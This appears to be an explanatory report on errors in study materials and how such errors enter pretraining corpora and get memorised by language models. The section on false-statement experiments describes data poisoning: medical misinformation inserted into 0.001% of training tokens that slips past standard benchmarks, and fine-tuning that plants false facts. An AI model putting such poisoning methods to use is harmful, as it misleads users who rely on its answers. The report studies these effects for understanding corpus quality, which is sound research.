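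Some of the problems were factual errors. Textbooks have repeated the story that 38 people watched the murder of Kitty Genovese and did nothing, which historical records largely contradict. They have also said that the personality of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker who survived an iron rod through the brain, changed permanently, leaving out evidence that he recovered well enough to work as a stagecoach driver. In other cases, textbooks presented one side of an active debate as settled, such as the debate over the effects of video-game violence. Judging such coverage depends more on the rater's own view of the evidence than judging factual errors does.

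Brown and Ferguson found a high degree of bias in the 2018 books and mixed results five years later. Coverage of the Genovese case and of video-game violence had improved, while coverage of corporal punishment and brain plasticity had become more biased. The newer books were also more likely to omit a problematic topic. Two raters scored each topic from 1, if the book did not cover it, to 4, if the coverage was completely unbiased. Brown acknowledged that the study's biggest limitation was its reliance on the judgment of two professors. Because the scale mixes omission with bias and the professors had chosen problematic topics in advance, the scores cannot show what share of a textbook's statements are false.

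School science books have had similar problems. In 2001, reviewers led by John Hubisz, a physicist at North Carolina State University, reported about 500 pages of errors in 12 popular middle-school science textbooks. One error was a map that showed the equator running through the southern United States. The total doesn't give an error rate without a count of the statements the reviewers checked.

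In the best-known comparison of encyclopedias, *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (Jim Giles, *Nature*, 2005), experts reviewed science entries from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without knowing which was which. In 42 pairs of entries, they found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per entry) and 123 in Britannica (about three). Only eight of the errors were serious, four in each encyclopedia. Britannica rejected the findings, and *Nature* stood by them. The totals include omissions, so they overstate the number of false sentences.

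### Rates per question, per answer and per book

The counts below use different items and different standards of error:

| Material | Item counted | Number of items | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions, Bates and colleagues | Question | 602 | Two final-year undergraduates | 5% incorrect or seriously flawed |
| Chemistry questions, Galloway and Burns | Question | 420 | One coder, with spot checks | 4% had a wrong answer |
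| Chemistry questions, Fergus and colleagues | Question | 949 | Two coders | 0–7% had a wrong answer, depending on the class |
| Biomedical questions, Bottomley and Denny | Question | Questions from 107 students | Researchers | Under 10% incorrect |
| Brainly answers | Answer | Unknown | Site moderators | Up to 30% deleted, including irrelevant answers |
| Student flashcards | Card | None | Nobody | No known error rate |
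| Paid solutions | Solution | None | Nobody | No known error rate |
| Wikipedia science entries | Entry | 42 | Subject experts | About 4 errors or omissions per entry |
| Britannica science entries | Entry | 42 | Subject experts | About 3 errors or omissions per entry |

A longer item has more chances to contain an error. If each statement has probability *r* of being false, independently of the others, the probability that an item with *n* statements contains at least one false statement is

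1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

Students in the survey by Zung and colleagues reported an average of about 77 cards per set in the subject for which they used flashcards most. If 5% of cards were wrong, sets of this size would contain about four wrong cards on average, and 98% of them would contain at least one. An auditor could truthfully report an error rate of 5% per card or 98% per set. The actual rate per set would probably be somewhat lower because errors tend to cluster, since a student who misunderstands one idea may get several cards wrong.

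The same arithmetic can make a reliable book look bad. A textbook with 5,000 statements, of which 0.1% are false, has one-fiftieth the error rate per statement of that flashcard set, yet more than 99% of such books would contain at least one error. Cassidy and colleagues found that 89% of psychology textbooks misdescribe statistical significance, which is also a rate per book, and on a single topic. Comparing it with the 5% for physics questions therefore can't show that students are more accurate than textbooks.

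An average error rate can also hide the topics that matter most, where errors are concentrated. If 5% of answers are wrong and the mistakes are scattered, correct answers will greatly outnumber any particular wrong one. But if the mistakes concentrate on a few ideas, such as the p-value, most pages on those ideas could contain the same mistake while the overall rate stays at 5%. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would have to sample many answers to the same question and record the specific mistake in each wrong one.

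## How much study material corpora hold, and how to count its errors

No known open corpus has a label for study pages, so researchers have to estimate their share from labels made for other purposes.

### Topics and formats

WebOrganizer sorts web pages by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each. To build it, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, had a large language model label sample pages and trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels. They then ran the classifiers over a 200-billion-token corpus drawn from Common Crawl.

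None of the 576 combinations of topic and format corresponds to study pages. The topic Education & Jobs makes up 5.5% of the corpus, but it covers teaching, training and academic life. A page that teaches a subject goes under that subject, so the chi-square handout would belong to Science & Technology (4.1%), along with biology papers and engineering news.

The formats come somewhat closer. The last column below gives each format's share after an educational-quality filter keeps the highest-scoring text, roughly 30 billion tokens.

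| Format | Typical contents | Share of corpus | Share after filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q&A Forum | Quora, Stack Exchange | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Tutorial | Khan Academy courses, recipes, DIY instructions | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Structured Data | Glossaries, dictionaries, datasheets | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Knowledge Article | Wikipedia and similar reference pages | 3.6% | 15.2% |
| Personal Blog | One person's experiences and opinions | 22.9% | 16.2% |

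Homework answers fit best under Q&A Forum, so they probably make up less than 1% of this corpus. The categories don't give a similar upper limit for handouts. For example, the copy of the chi-square handout is on a blog, so a classifier might label it Personal Blog, a category made up mostly of pages that have nothing to do with studying.

If topic and format were independent, which Wettig and colleagues consider a reasonable approximation, scientific Q&A would make up about 0.03% of the corpus, or 66 million tokens. Even this small share of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would be about 5 billion tokens. The filter also keeps more of this kind of material, retaining roughly 22% of the Q&A forums and 58% of Science & Technology, compared with about 15% of all the text.

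### Chegg and eNotes

Counting pages by web address can identify particular study sites. *Top scoring URLs using MEDU by MMLU Subset*, from the open model-building project Marin, lists the most common sites among pages that scored in the top 10% for usefulness. The scores are specific to subject areas of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models.

Chegg has 40,781 of the 29.4 million pages in the sciences (0.14%) and ranks 15th. The study-guide site eNotes has 108,256 of the 28.3 million pages in the humanities (0.38%), slightly more than the *Christian Science Monitor*. These counts don't show what the pages contain. Chegg sells its solutions to subscribers, so many of its pages may have a question but little of the answer.

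Brainly, Quizlet and Course Hero are not among the 15 largest science sites, so none can have more pages in that list than Chegg, at least under a single address. The share depends heavily on what counts as a study page. Students also ask for help on Mathematics Stack Exchange and Physics Forums, and adding them to Chegg would raise the share from 0.14% to about 1.5%.

This method can't cover most of the list. The 15 largest sites hold only 5% of the science pages, and the rest are spread over about 1.95 million sites averaging 14 pages each. Handouts from teachers and notes from students' blogs would mostly be on these smaller sites, and nobody can recognize them from a ranking of site names.

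### Login walls and AI-written pages

Wettig and colleagues use a format called Truncated for incomplete pages, including those that require a payment or a login. It makes up 0.9% of the corpus, but it also includes video descriptions and image galleries. The crawler collected only fragments of the restricted pages, not the solutions behind the payment or login, so the 0.9% doesn't measure how many of those solutions exist.

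The WebOrganizer shares also describe an older web. Wettig and colleagues took their text from a pool called DCLM. According to *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025), DCLM's latest snapshot dates from the end of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at about that time, so the corpus can contain very few study pages written by chatbots. Students can now generate a flashcard set or a homework answer in seconds, and Chegg uses AI too.

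No known study has counted AI-written study pages in a pretraining corpus. These pages could raise or lower the error rate. Recent models answer many school questions more accurately than students do, so AI may be replacing wrong answers with right ones. But a model that has learned a wrong definition can repeat it in different words across thousands of pages. Deduplication would leave most of those pages in place, so the corpus would contain a systematic error with a single origin.

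### Error flags on 4.5 million documents

People cannot check billions of pages by hand, but a language model can at least read millions of them. The data-selection paper *AutoData* used Gemini 3 Flash to look for errors in 4.48 million documents from ClimbMix, an English corpus that Nvidia built from Common Crawl. For each document, the model had to list the false factual claims, quote each one exactly and explain in a sentence why it was wrong.

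The instructions tell the model to list an error only if it is confident that a claim is wrong, because "false positives are worse than false negatives". Errors in dates, numbers, names, events and attributions count, but opinions, vague generalizations and most outdated statements do not. The model lists invalid reasoning separately.

The model flagged at least one factual error in 28% of the documents. The average across all documents was 0.35 flagged errors, or about one per 1,800 tokens if these documents are as long as the corpus average. This rate comes from a real pretraining corpus, but it covers web pages of every kind, and *AutoData* reports no human check of the flags.

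The list of claims that count omits definitions, so the model could detect the handout's error and still pass over it. It might also fail to detect the error, since it may have learned the same definition from similar pages. An automatic checker is most likely to have learned the errors that many authors share.

In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel and colleagues labelled 23.6 billion documents for technical correctness on a five-level scale, where "highly correct" requires precise definitions and the second-lowest level covers errors in terminology. However, the labels come from a model with only half a billion parameters, trained to imitate a larger one. It is doubtful that such a small model can tell the correct definition of a p-value from a fluent wrong one. Each label also applies to a whole document, so it doesn't identify which sentence is wrong.

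### How many errors a checker finds

Iwamoto and colleagues, who classified the 234 Nikkei corrections, also tested how well language models find such errors. They replaced words in Nikkei articles to imitate real mistakes, for example by changing a name, a date or a unit. The test had 1,200 cases, 100 of them unaltered. They gave GPT-5.4 six worked examples and asked it to mark the wrong words without looking anything up.

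Of the words it marked, 78.7% were wrong (its precision), but it found only 38.8% of all the wrong words (its recall). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.787 × 0.388 / (0.787 + 0.388) ≈ 0.52.

In a text with 1,000 wrong words, a model with these scores would mark 388 of them, along with about 105 correct words. F1 is always closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a checker cannot get a high score by marking very little or by marking everything.

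GPT-5.4 did best when the surrounding text revealed the error and much worse when the task required outside knowledge. Wrong units and misplaced digits were relatively easy because they often produce absurd results, such as a record human body weight of 635 grams. Real mistakes were far harder than artificial ones, and F1 fell to 16.9% on 147 cases made from actual corrections.

These were edited Japanese newspaper articles, so the figures may not apply to English study pages. A newer model, or one with a search engine, might do much better. But mistakes in handouts are probably more like the real corrections than the artificial ones, in that the surrounding text seldom reveals them.

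### Correcting the count

An imperfect checker can still produce a good estimate if researchers know how often it goes wrong. They need two figures. Sensitivity is the probability that the checker flags a wrong answer, which is the same as recall. Specificity is the probability that it passes a correct one. The flags then come from two sources:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

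Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. F1 can't replace specificity here because F1 leaves out the correct words that the checker didn't flag.

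Suppose a checker flags 5% of homework answers and has a sensitivity of 0.5. The estimate then depends almost entirely on specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated true error rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 8.2% |
| 0.97 | 4.3% |
| 0.95 | 0% |
| 0.93 | −4.7% |

With a specificity of 0.97, 500 flags among 10,000 answers would include about 213 real errors and 287 false alarms, and the checker would miss another 213 errors. At 0.95, false alarms alone account for all the flags. The last row gives a negative error rate, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives a negative result whenever the flagged share is smaller than the share of correct items that the checker flags by mistake.

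Researchers therefore have to measure specificity precisely, which requires people to check many items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. Its AI judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. If an error checker with the same sensitivity and specificity flagged 5% of answers, the estimated true error rate would be about 2.2%. But with only 94 dissimilar pairs, the judge's true specificity could be anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.99, so the true error rate could be anywhere from zero to about 4.5%.

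The weaker checker in the table, with a specificity of 0.97, would need much more human work. To estimate the true error rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, people would have to verify about 4,600 correct answers just to measure the checker's specificity. They could get the same precision without any AI by checking a random sample of about 1,600 answers and counting the errors. A human audit would therefore be better for a single site like Brainly.

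An automatic checker is worthwhile when researchers can measure its accuracy once and then use it on many sites or subjects. That only works if its accuracy stays the same across them, and a model may well be better at history dates than at chemistry. Accuracy figures from Japanese newspapers can't be used to correct a count of errors on English flashcards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the human-checked items by the same sampling method as the main sample.

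Sensitivity and the flagged share must also be measured on the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes its correction as only a rough illustration because it measured the two on different units. This matters for the 28% in *AutoData*, which is a rate per document. Suppose each document makes 20 checkable statements and the model flags half of the documents that contain an error. If it never raised a false alarm, the true rate would be 56% of documents. If it wrongly flagged 1% of correct statements, it would flag about 18% of error-free documents, and the true rate would be about 31%. If it wrongly flagged 1.5% of correct statements, the true rate would be only about 8%. Without a human check of the flags, we cannot choose among these figures.

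### Errors created by text extraction

Collecting text from web pages can introduce false statements that the pages did not contain. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Web-Crawled Data for High-Quality Fine-Tuning*, examined 573,960 Chinese school mathematics problems with solutions that a crawler had collected. In one of them, 3² − 1² = 8 had become 32 − 12 = 8 because the software lost the superscripts. A model trained on the stored text would therefore be trained on a false equation, even though the teacher's page was correct.

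The same loss would make a chi-square calculation wrong. The formula (634 − 660)²/660 + (246 − 220)²/220 gives about 4.10. If each raised 2 becomes an ordinary 2 that multiplies the bracket, the sum comes to about 0.16, but the stored text would still give 4.10 as the answer.

Simple rules can repair only some of this damage. "cm2" almost always means square centimetres, so a rule can restore the raised 2. But "62" may be the number 62 or 6², and software has to check the rest of the solution to tell which. In one problem about circles, the line 3.14 × 62 = 3.14 × 36 shows that "62" means 6². The question was also missing the statement that the large circle's radius was three times the small one's, which could be recovered only from the answer.

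Extraction errors are common enough to affect large corpora. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested Trafilatura, the extraction tool behind FineWeb, on a benchmark of 7,887 web pages. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the formulas it extracted had an average similarity of 0.61 to the correct versions, compared with 0.94 for a tool based on a small language model. Many of the differences may be harmless changes of notation, so 0.61 doesn't mean that 39% of the formulas were false.

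*Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) describes a process that displays each page in a text browser, which preserves equations, and then uses a language model to clean up the result. The model also corrects typographical errors, so it might fix a student's mistake without any notice or, if it misreads the page, introduce a new one.

An auditor who reads only the stored text will blame the page's author for errors that the extraction software made, and may credit the author with the software's corrections. Automatic labels are little help so far. *Essential-Web v1.0* labels extraction errors such as broken mathematics, but on a random sample the small model that assigns these labels agreed only weakly with stronger models, scoring 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. To trace an error to its source, the auditor has to compare the stored text with the original page, which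 may have changed or disappeared by then.

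## How repetition makes a model store a false statement

An error in a pretraining corpus affects a model's answers only if training leaves some trace of it in the model's parameters. Researchers call this memorization, and it takes two forms. Verbatim memorization is the ability to reproduce a passage of training text word for word. Factual recall is the ability to answer a question with a fact from that text, in any wording. A model could have either ability without the other. For example, it could define the p-value wrongly without being able to recite any handout, or complete a handout that contains the wrong definition when given the first half and still define the p-value correctly when a user asks.

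### Testing for memorization

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of verbatim memorization. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain a passage of *k* tokens followed directly by *s*, and the model produces exactly *s* when given that passage and made to pick the most probable token at every step. To test the chi-square handout, a researcher would give the model the text before the handout's definition and check whether it continues with the same wording.

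Carlini and colleagues tested whether GPT-Neo models could reproduce the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, of passages from their training corpus, the Pile. The sample deliberately included many repeated passages. A model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of them exactly. Because any fluent model can guess some continuations, such as "due to chance alone", the researchers also tested a GPT-2 model of similar size trained on different text. It completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and common phrases.

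Models also reproduce more stored text when the prompt includes more of the original passage. The largest GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Some stored text therefore comes out only after a long stretch of the original page, which a student asking a plain question is unlikely to type.

Tests of factual recall usually have the model finish a sentence with the right name, or compare the probabilities it gives to a right and a wrong answer. Their results can differ from those of a verbatim recall test. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a corpus with chosen texts inserted a known number of times. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage made it measurably easier for an 8-billion-parameter model to predict, but the model began reproducing the passage word for word only at 16 copies. The format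 of the question also affects the results. Models trained on the answers to a reasoning test in one format did worse on those same questions in another format than on questions they had never seen.

### Number of exposures

Carlini and colleagues compared passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times in the Pile. The share that a model could reproduce rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. Models seldom reproduced passages with only a few copies. Model size had a similar effect, with a tenfold larger model reproducing 19 percentage points more of the sample. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that memorization in newer models also rises nearly log-linearly with model size, and that the total number of memorized sequences still grew despite deduplication.

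How well a model learns a fact also depends on repetition. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when more documents mentioned both, and the paper found causal as well as correlational evidence for this link. Larger models did better on rare facts, but they would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on them.

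In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) made this kind of count more exact. They labelled every mention of a person, place or thing in the English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", and then trained 12 models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on the text. This let them count the sections that had mentioned both halves of a fact. The count predicted the models' accuracy better than counts of either half alone or the number of people who had viewed the Wikipedia page. Larger models were better at facts that appeared in at least 100 sections but hardly better at rarer ones.

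Frequency did not fully explain which facts a model learned. The largest model learned about 8% of the facts in the rarest group during training and forgot about 5% of those in the most frequent group. For frequent facts, correct answers were more common when the text named both halves of the fact instead of using a pronoun or a description. If the same holds for definitions, flashcards may be unusually easy to learn from, because they put the term beside its meaning. But this finding is a correlation, and it concerns named things such as people and countries.

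Memorization also depends on the size of the rest of the corpus. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models trained on the larger corpus memorized them less. With 16 copies in 100 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model could fill in a missing detail of an invented biography almost perfectly when given the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. If relative frequency were all that mattered, 16 copies in that corpus would correspond to 2,400 in FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. This estimate is rough because the experiment covered only a fivefold difference in corpus size, and larger models need fewer copies.

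### Forgetting and rewording

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how models learn individual facts. They wrote passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and added them to the training data while continuing to train OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical form, and some ten times in different wordings, with 100 training steps between appearances. The researchers then measured the probability the models assigned to the correct ending of a sentence from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a new sentence that combined several of the passage's facts.

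Each exposure immediately raised these probabilities, which fell again while the model trained on other text. The gain was largest for the original sentence and smallest for the combined one. Identical copies raised the probabilities more than reworded ones did, but their effect faded faster, so the two had similar effects by the end. Rewording also almost closed the gap between the original sentence and its paraphrase.

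A simplified calculation shows why the spacing matters. Suppose each exposure adds 1 to the logarithm of a wrong definition's probability, and a fraction *f* of the total gain is left when the next exposure arrives. After many exposures the gain levels off at

1 / (1 − *f*).

If exposures are frequent and *f* is 0.8, the gain is 5, and a definition that began with a probability of 0.001 reaches about 0.15. If exposures are rare and *f* is 0.1, the definition reaches only about 0.003, however long training continues. Real forgetting slows down over time instead of removing a fixed fraction, but gains still accumulate only if the model sees the statement again before it has lost most of the previous gain.

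When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of a training run, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized them. Texts inserted only in the last quarter were memorized better than texts with the same number of copies spread throughout the run.

Chang and colleagues (2024) found that a model gained no more from an exposure late in training than from an early one. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on random strings of 100 zeros and ones and found that the models needed fewer exposures to memorize a string as training went on. Some of their largest one-layer models, with only 57 million parameters, eventually memorized a new string after seeing it once. The two results may be compatible, because the earliest OLMo model in Chang's study had already trained on about 170 billion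 tokens, and any speed-up might have come before then. Random strings are also very different from sentences. Both teams found that larger models gain more from each exposure.

Rewording seems to matter most when a model has to use a fact instead of reciting it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on one repeated statement. Extending training from 24 to 192 steps did not help the model apply the fact, combine it with others or reason about what would follow if it were different. Training on 24 different prompts for the same 192 steps narrowed the accuracy gap to 5.4 percentage points. Wei and colleagues found that their larger model, given only a name, recalled more of a biography after training on many paraphrases than on the same number of identical copies.

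### One handout and hundreds of flashcard sets

On this evidence, a mistake that appears in a single handout will probably have little effect. Even if FineWeb contains ten copies of the page from ten snapshots, that is far fewer than the experiments suggest a model needs to store the mistake, unless the model is very large or the copies appear late in training.

A model is much more likely to store a mistake that students copy into hundreds of flashcard sets, and deduplication removes few of the copies because the software compares whole documents. Suppose two students each make a set of 77 cards with 20 words per card, and the only card they share is a wrong definition, copied word for word. The sets have 16 five-word sequences in common out of about 3,000 different ones, so their similarity *s* is about 0.005. The chance that the software matches the sets is effectively zero, so both copies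 of the definition stay in the training data.

Edited copies of whole handouts can also go undetected as duplicates. If a teacher changes every tenth word, half of the five-word sequences change and the probability of a match falls to about 0.2%, even though the meaning, including the mistake, may be exactly the same.

According to *FictionalQA* (2025), earlier studies consistently found that deduplication reduces memorization, and often found that it improves the model overall. But it mainly removes identical copies, which help a model recite text, so the reworded copies that help it answer questions remain. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, adds that models can memorize text by combining passages that only partly overlap, so near-copies can reinforce one another even for verbatim recall.

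Students make both exact and reworded copies. Suppose 300 students took the same wrong definition from a textbook, reworded it at the same rate as the flashcard users in the California survey, and published their sets. About 220 sets would contain exact copies and 80 would contain reworded ones. Because the sets would otherwise differ, nearly all the copies could remain in the corpus.

### Experiments with false statements

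The experiments so far used invented or ordinary text, but others have inserted statements that contradict known facts. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in the Pile with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. In one test, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, 2,000 false articles about vaccines, amounting to one million of 100 billion tokens, increased harmful content by 4.8%. Although that share is tiny, 2,000 articles may be a substantial part of a corpus's text on one medical topic.

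In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters further training on true and false statements about 52 subjects, such as the capital of France, and varied the share that were false. The statements came in many styles and formats. When 10% of them were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%. The share of answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25–35%, so the models were mostly replacing right answers with wrong ones, not becoming more uncertain. The answers also changed abruptly after long stable periods.

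These doses are much more concentrated than anything on the web, since the further training contained only statements about the chosen subjects. The results show that a model can replace a fact it already had, but not how many wrong study pages it would take.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong decision

A model that has learned a false statement may not use it consistently. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and trained matching models the same way on the true capitals. They had each model play a guessing game with a board of eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The rule can correct any single wrong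 answer.

The results below are for 1,000 false statements per country. "Direct" means the model preferred the false capital to the true one when asked outright.

| Model | False capital, direct | False capital in game, true training | False capital in game, false training | Correct in game, true training | Correct in game, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
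| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

Nearly every direct answer was wrong, but most models still chose the right city in most games. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 percentage points, while its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points, so many of its new mistakes involved a third city. When some answers are based on the true capital and others on the false one, the rule can select a city that fits neither.

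The number of statements per country strongly affected the direct answers. The two smallest models preferred the false capital about 55% of the time at 500 statements per country and 100% of the time at 1,000. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters reached at least 98% with 128 statements, though the training setups differed between studies.

A model that answered a direct question correctly could still make the wrong decision. At the 500 dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one. The wording of a question can also reveal a hidden error. One model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly named the Chilean peso when asked only for the currency used in Chile's capital. When asked to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then gave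 the euro. Only four prompts passed the strict checks for this test, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how often.

Training on the true facts afterward restored the direct answers but not always the decisions. When false statements had replaced the true ones, corrected models preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time but won only 10.8% of games, slightly below chance. Models with the same correction but no false training won 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, which is closer to conditions on the web, accuracy fell from 88.8% before correction to 82.7% after it.

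Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a small model on 100 passages, with the false ones making up 1.76% of the text. (The model is Qwen3.5 in the main text but Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix.) When asked for summaries and briefings, models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183.

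A follow-up tested the effects of the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct count of 24 but called the charges "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58% of answers, while passages with the wrong count and the correct wording led to none. Definitional errors also misstate a relationship between ideas, so a model might lose the 660 and 220 in the chi-square handout but keep the false link between a p-value and chance.

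### Deliberate falsehoods and student mistakes

Deliberately inserted errors are often more consistent than student mistakes. All 1,000 false statements about a country named the same wrong capital. If students write 500 wrong answers to a homework question but make 50 different mistakes equally often, each mistake appears only ten times in the training data. An error appears all 500 times only if it is systematic, such as defining the p-value as the probability that a result is due to chance.

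The share of false text can mislead for the same reason. If scientific question-and-answer pages make up about 0.03% of a web corpus and 5% of their text is wrong, the errors make up about 0.0015% of the corpus, more than the 0.001% that Alber and colleagues inserted. But those errors would be spread over every branch of science, whereas the 2,000 false articles were all about vaccines.

The timing and concentration of the false statements also make the experiments more severe than ordinary pretraining. Tian and Rizoiu gave the statements to finished models, and for the two smallest, the statements made up 21–35% of the additional training text. Study pages are scattered throughout pretraining, which leaves long gaps in which a model can forget their errors, and correct statements elsewhere counteract them.

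The experiments may underestimate the problem in one respect, however, because most of the inserted statements contradicted facts that appeared many times in the models' training data, such as the capital of France. The wrong definition of the p-value appears on study pages and in most of the psychology textbooks that Cassidy and colleagues examined, so a model may be trained on it often from the start and have much less to unlearn.

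## What a model answers when its sources disagree

Most errors on study pages contradict correct statements elsewhere in the pretraining corpus. A model that has stored both versions gives each a probability, and the answer a user sees depends on those probabilities and on how the software selects an output.

### Seventy right pages and thirty wrong ones

Suppose that 70 of 100 pages give the right answer and 30 share the same mistake. The best predictor then gives the right answer a probability of 0.7. Software that samples from these probabilities will be wrong 30% of the time, but software that always takes the most probable answer will be right every time.

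Chatbots often work somewhere between these extremes, using a setting called temperature, *T*. It changes the probability *pᵢ* of each option to

*pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*),

where the sum runs over all the options. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower temperatures favour the most probable option. In the example, the error rate falls to about 16% at a temperature of 0.5 and 3% at 0.25. (Real software applies the temperature to each token, so treating a whole answer as one choice is a simplification.)

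Real pages also differ in style, and a model can use the difference. Suppose the same 100 pages divide as follows:

| Style of page | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference work | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| Class handout | 10 | 25 | 71% |
| All pages | 70 | 30 | 30% |

The loss is now smallest when the model matches the proportions within each style. This lowers the average loss from about 0.61 to 0.39, so training favours a model that can tell the styles apart. But when a prompt reads like a handout, that model gives the wrong answer about 71% of the time, or every time if the software takes the most probable answer.

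A plain question doesn't exactly match either style. If the model assigns probability *h* to the text being a handout, the probability of the wrong answer is about 0.71*h* + 0.08(1 − *h*). This exceeds one half only when *h* is above roughly two thirds, so the right answer would still be the most probable one for most plain questions.

### Scattered errors and shared ones

A correct answer can win without a majority, as long as it appears on more pages than any single wrong answer. Suppose only 40 of 100 pages are right. If the other 60 are spread evenly over six different wrong answers, each of those has 10 pages and the correct answer comes first. If the 60 agree, the correct answer loses. Lowering the temperature helps in the first case and does harm in the second:

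| Temperature | Correct answers, six different errors | Correct answers, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Most probable answer only | 100% | 0% |

*Transcendence* (2024) proves a simple version of the first case. If a source gives correct answers except for a fixed share of random ones, a model that reproduces its output will outperform it at a low enough temperature. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with many sources in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs about fictional people and places, generated by simulated writers who each had 20% of the facts right and made independent mistakes. With 100 writers, the model's most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the writers.

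This remedy depends on having many pages. If each page independently has a 30% chance of giving the same wrong answer, that answer will have a majority about 2% of the time among 25 pages, but 22% of the time among three. Rare topics are therefore at greater risk even when nobody copies. Adding more pages doesn't help if they all take their answer from one textbook.

Abreu and colleagues point out that nonexperts often share misconceptions. A model can still outperform its sources if people write mainly about what they know, because most of the text on each topic then comes from people who understand it. Study pages tend not to meet this condition, since students write most about material they are still learning.

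Many people clearly share the same mistakes about p-values. In *Not a panacea*, medical students judged six false statements about p-values after reading each of three research abstracts. On average they accepted between 1.76 and 2.85 of the six, depending on the abstract and the information in it. The average false statement was therefore accepted by 29–48% of students, far more agreement than careless slips would produce. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) reports an older survey in which only 6 of 30 statistics teachers and none of the 44 students rejected all six false statements.

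### Training on contradictory answers

Correct statements may also have the advantage of being consistent with each other. A model that learns the rules of arithmetic can predict every correct solution, but it has to memorize each random mistake separately.

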